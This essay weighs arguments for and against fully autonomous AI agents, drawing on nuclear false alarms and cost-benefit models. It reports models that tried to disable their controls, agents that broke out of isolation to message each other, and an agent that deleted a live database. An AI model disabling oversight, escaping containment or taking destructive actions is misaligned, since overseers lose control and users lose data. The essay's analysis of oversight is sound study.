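Choosing a level for each kind of action assumes that every level is open to the designer. In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the highest one shouldn't be. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints people have set, and argue that nobody should develop one. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

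1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people have handed over to it.
2. The more control people hand over, the greater the risks to people, especially to their safety.
3. A fully autonomous agent could override whatever control people meant to keep, so they might be unable to prevent the worst harms.
4. Fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit, and semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
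5. People shouldn't develop a technology that has grave foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.
6. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The paper doesn't state step 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Fourteen values

To support the claim that risk rises with autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values and judged how greater autonomy affects each one. Some risks are inherent, meaning they come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. Some rise with autonomy, and others are mixed because more autonomy brings both new benefits and new risks. A value can have inherent risks and also fall into one of the other two categories.

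| Value | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Robots could defuse bombs or remove poisons | Steps that seem safe could combine to cause harm, or an agent could get around a guardrail | Risk rises |
| Privacy | An agent could keep a task confidential from everyone but its provider | An agent with access to phone calls and social media could publish intimate details | Risk rises |
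| Efficiency | People could get more done in less time | Finding and fixing a chain of errors could be slow and stressful | Mixed |
| Assistiveness | An agent could help a blind person use busy stairs | Companies could replace employees with agents | Mixed |

Risk also rises for accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, security, trust and truthfulness, bringing the total to nine values. The verdict is also mixed for equity, relevance and sustainability, bringing the number of mixed verdicts to five.

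The method couldn't have found a value that autonomy simply improves, because it has no category for one. It also records effects that people have said might happen, without estimating their likelihood or severity. The count of nine to five therefore can't show that the harms outweigh the benefits. A single catastrophic safety risk could outweigh every benefit on the list, and a large fall in road deaths could outweigh many small risks.

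Responsibility and human agency are not separate entries. Adding responsibility would probably have strengthened the case against full autonomy, because an L5 user has so little control over or knowledge of what the agent does. Adding human agency would have had a mixed effect, since delegation can give people new options while taking decisions away from them.

### The false alarm of June 1980

Mitchell and colleagues end their paper with a nuclear false alarm to show why people must be able to overrule a machine. In 1980, they write, computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and only people comparing different warning systems discovered the mistake.

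The UPI (2019) article that Mitchell and colleagues cite is mainly about a different false alarm. On 9 November 1979, data from a war game got into the live warning system, and President Carter's national security adviser heard that more than 2,000 missiles were on their way. But their date is defensible, because a similar false alarm happened in 1980.

The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, describes the events of 3 June. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first warning, the display showed 2,020 missiles. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

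Two senators later investigated and traced the error to a faulty chip (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). The air defence headquarters, NORAD, constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

Staff realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because only people could order a response. A State Department official made the same point to the Secretary of State. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm that played no direct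 part in decisions to retaliate.

This is good evidence for keeping people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, partly because a simple program that compared the display with the sensors could also have caught the error. People didn't perform perfectly either, since Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again when the fault came back on 6 June.

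The staff also had two advantages that most people who oversee agents lack. They could check the warning against sensors that the faulty chip didn't affect, and they were well practised. In 18 months they had held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, almost seven a day. A traveller who approves a payment based on the agent's own description has neither advantage.

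UPI's article includes an example that better supports Mitchell and colleagues' argument. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false because a real first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles. This time the sensors themselves were wrong, and a person caught the error using knowledge that wasn't in the sensor data.

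Such successes may also depend on luck. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that the 1980 alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

### Whether "no clear benefit" is still true

If "fully autonomous" means L5, the claim that such agents have no clear benefit is no longer plausible. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and agents monitor computer systems when nobody is awake to approve their actions. Ghanem gives more examples from software security, such as sorting alerts, feeding a program random inputs to find faults, and testing a repair on a few machines before applying it to the rest. This work involves too many actions for anyone to review carefully, and delay helps the attacker.

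The evidence from Anthropic's own staff is more ambiguous. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people can intervene a good deal less without getting worse results. But they still intervened about three times a session, so the figures can't show that eliminating intervention would help.

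Mitchell and colleagues' definition is narrower than L5, and their claim is easier to defend under it. All of these systems work within limits people have set. It is much harder to think of a job that requires an agent to exceed its limits. If the limits prevent useful work, someone can widen them, and Ghanem recommends recording who made each such decision.

The narrower definition raises a problem about coding agents in closed environments. An agent that can write any program, but only on a computer with no outside connection, is fully autonomous according to the table in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, but not according to the definition in the text if the closed environment counts as a constraint and the agent can't get out.

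By the definition in the text, whether an agent is fully autonomous depends on how well its container constrains it. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages on a bulletin board, when they were supposed to stay isolated during a security test, exceeded their constraints without being designed to. A developer could therefore build a fully autonomous agent by accident, and would need to test the container as thoroughly as the agent to avoid this. Containers also don't suit every job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some applications need an agent to act directly in the world, as the traveller's agent must to book a flight.

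### A ban or a limit

Even if risk always rose with autonomy, that alone would not justify a ban. Suppose that moving an agent from L4 to L5 raises the chance of a serious error from 1% to 2% per task and saves €10 of someone's time. If the error costs €200, the average harm rises by €2 per task, so the change is worthwhile. If the error costs €10 million, the average harm rises by €100,000, far more than the time saved is worth. The chance of error doubles in both cases, and only the severity of the harm differs. This supports limiting autonomy where errors would be grave, but does not rule out other uses.

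Unlike such a limit, a ban can be applied without knowing in advance how much harm an agent could do. This is hard to predict for an agent that writes its own code, because it can gain new capabilities partway through a task. The PocketOS agent began with a routine job in a test environment and ended by deleting a live database. A general ban on running unsupervised is reasonable for agents that can gain new capabilities and use them outside a closed environment, because nobody can say beforehand which tasks are harmless. For an agent with fixed capabilities, such as one that only restarts servers, a ban would give up the agent's benefits for little gain in safety.

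Feng and colleagues give another reason not to focus only on the top level of autonomy. An L5 agent that can earn money by itself is about as risky as an L4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve". Banning L5 agents would therefore do little to reduce the risk if users could still approve L4 agents' actions carelessly.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define "fully autonomous" differently. They use a scale from 1990 on which a first-level system achieves the objectives it is given, a second-level system adapts to changes in its surroundings, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. A fully autonomous AI is a third-level system without responsible human oversight. The traveller's L5 agent would not qualify, because it may change the route but may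 not replace the trip with an objective of its own.

The best of the 12 arguments by Adewumi and colleagues concerns systems that change their goals. Developers can't test an agent on a goal it hasn't yet adopted. The paper cites experiments by Meinke and others in which leading models, when strongly pushed to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. If a system can replace its goals and also resist correction, its good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

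Some of the other arguments are weaker. The paper cites a sharp rise in media reports of AI incidents from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. But far more people were using AI by then, and journalists were paying more attention, so the rise can't show that each use had become riskier. The paper also argues for keeping people involved where full automation would be possible and profitable, so that workers can learn new skills. This may be kind, but people who only approve an agent's work can lose skills instead.

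Adewumi and colleagues also answer six objections. One, which draws on Kant, is that a truly autonomous AI would be ethical, because autonomy means acting on universal moral principles. They reply that people are autonomous and still start wars. Another is that developers can build "friendly" AI whose goals include human welfare. They reply that developers already try this, using training methods that can produce flattery and cheating.

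The conclusion is hard to dispute, partly because of how the paper defines fully autonomous agents. Few people would defend an AI that sets its own goals without responsible oversight. In practice, people disagree about what responsible oversight requires, and the paper leaves that question to developers and others in each field.

### The case for letting some agents run alone

Feng and colleagues would let developers build L5 agents for closed environments, and possibly for work so complex that a user's corrections make the result worse. Their strongest point is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so society can use powerful agents without leaving them unsupervised.

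Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. It expects such rules to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and thinks regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding that friction, but its later experiment, in which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, supports the argument. Mitchell and colleagues also don't demand approval of every action. They want people to keep some control. Both sides would be satisfied if someone watched an agent and could redirect it, though they might both object to an L5 user having only an emergency switch.

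Some people argue more directly that refusing autonomy also harms people. If human drivers seriously injure 100 people over some distance and driverless cars would injure 15, insisting on human drivers means 85 more serious injuries. Adewumi and colleagues cite a similar argument by Riesen for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. If such weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws these would be or how anyone could confirm the weapons' reliability. This is a serious objection to using them now, but it wouldn't apply to a machine whose reliability had been measured.

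Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 paper on human oversight argues that people have to assess agents while they run, because agents are so flexible that nobody can list all their possible failures beforehand. It also argues that using agents weakens the abilities people need to do this. The semi-autonomous agents that the 2025 paper prefers are safer only if people can use the control they keep.

### Where the positions differ

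Much of the disagreement disappears once each side says what it means by "full" autonomy.

| Agent | No user involvement (Feng and colleagues) | Runs its own code beyond set constraints (Mitchell and colleagues) | Sets its own goals without oversight (Adewumi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books travel alone, using only supplied tools | Yes | No | No |
| Writes code alone in a closed environment | Yes | No, if the environment holds | No |
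| Writes and runs any code it likes on live systems, for a goal its owner chose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picks its own projects, and writes and runs any code it likes, with nobody responsible for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three groups would oppose the agent in the last row. The agent in the third row is harder to judge, and it is the one businesses have most reason to want.

They also differ over what to compare an agent with. Mitchell and colleagues compare a fully autonomous agent with a semi-autonomous one under human control, while defenders of autonomy often compare it with an unaided person. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, provide a model for the comparison that matters most here, between an AI alone and a person using its advice. Let *v*(*A*) be how much the AI's information could reduce the expected loss from a decision, and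 *v*(*A*, *H*) how much the AI's and the person's information could reduce it together. Let *P* be the extra loss that results when the person combines the two badly. The person improves on the AI's own decision only if

*v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*) > *P*

What the person knows and the AI doesn't must outweigh the mistakes the person makes in using the AI's advice. One such mistake is counting the same evidence twice. A doctor might see a worrying blood test and then an AI's warning, and become very confident of the diagnosis, even though the AI based its warning on the same test.

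Amin and colleagues show that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes the better decisions. When a doctor and an AI rely on mostly the same evidence, they may never do best together at any stage. This result comes from a model, not from measurements of real doctors. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a loss, so it doesn't cover matters of preference, such as whether a traveller would rather sleep late or arrive early.

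*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) favours systems in which people and agents work together, but accepts that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves. Adewumi and colleagues would put no time limit on a ban on fully autonomous agents, since they think some of their arguments will always apply. Their view is more convincing for agents that choose their own goals than for agents that do a fixed job without help.

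People also disagree about how valuable the power to refuse is for someone who would often refuse wrongly. Suppose a person's refusals cost €10 each in 99 cases and could prevent a loss of €5,000 in the hundredth. The 99 refusals cost €990 in total, so the power to refuse is worth having if the person reliably uses it in the hundredth case. If they recognise that case only 13.6% of the time, they save an average of €680, which is less than the refusals cost.

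This calculation treats refusal only as a way to catch errors, but people are also entitled to refuse things done in their own name, such as a trip they would enjoy but don't want to take. That doesn't entitle them to make mistakes at someone else's expense, as the controller at Überlingen did. An emergency switch can also be worth keeping even if people would usually be wrong to press it, because an agent's goals may be wrong in a way that no test revealed.

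The evidence is thin on both sides, so the answer depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Mitchell and colleagues expect supporters of full autonomy to show a clear benefit. Feng and colleagues want developers to prove to an outside body that an agent stays within its level of autonomy. Anthropic puts the burden on those who want to require particular forms of oversight, and Ghanem says there should be no presumption in favour of human involvement.

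Developers are usually best placed to provide evidence of an agent's safety, because they have the logs and can run the tests. They also profit from selling the agent, so it seems fair to make them show that it is safe enough to run alone. The evidence required should depend on how much harm a failure could cause. A company can try out an agent that sorts company files, keep backups, and learn from the agent's mistakes. When a failure could kill people, developers need the evidence before they release the agent, and testing alone may not provide it. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a fatal accident less than once in a million tasks, a tester would need to see about three million tasks without one. For some uses, requiring developers to prove safety first would amount to a ban lasting years.

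### What competition changes

A developer that accepts all this may still lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and each earns €10 million a year while both keep a human check. If one drops the check, its agent becomes faster and cheaper, and it earns €14 million while its rival earns €4 million. If both drop it, accidents put customers off and each earns €7 million. Each company therefore earns more by dropping the check, whatever the other does, but both earn less when they both drop it than when they both keep it.

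Fear, like profit, can lead to people having a smaller role in a system's decisions. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. It did so largely because it feared that an American first strike would kill those leaders before they could retaliate.

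Restraint can still be worthwhile when companies compete. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even though its rivals were still selling agents. The law can also make restraint more profitable. If a company without a human check had to pay €5 million a year for the harm its agents caused, its earnings would fall from €14 million to €9 million when its rival kept the check, and from €7 million to €2 million when its rival didn't. Keeping the check would then be more profitable in both cases.

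A binding rule would need to cover things that an inspector can verify. An inspector can check which systems an agent can access, whether its closed environment withstands attempts to break out, and whether the off-switch works, but can't easily tell whether a user thinks before clicking "approve".
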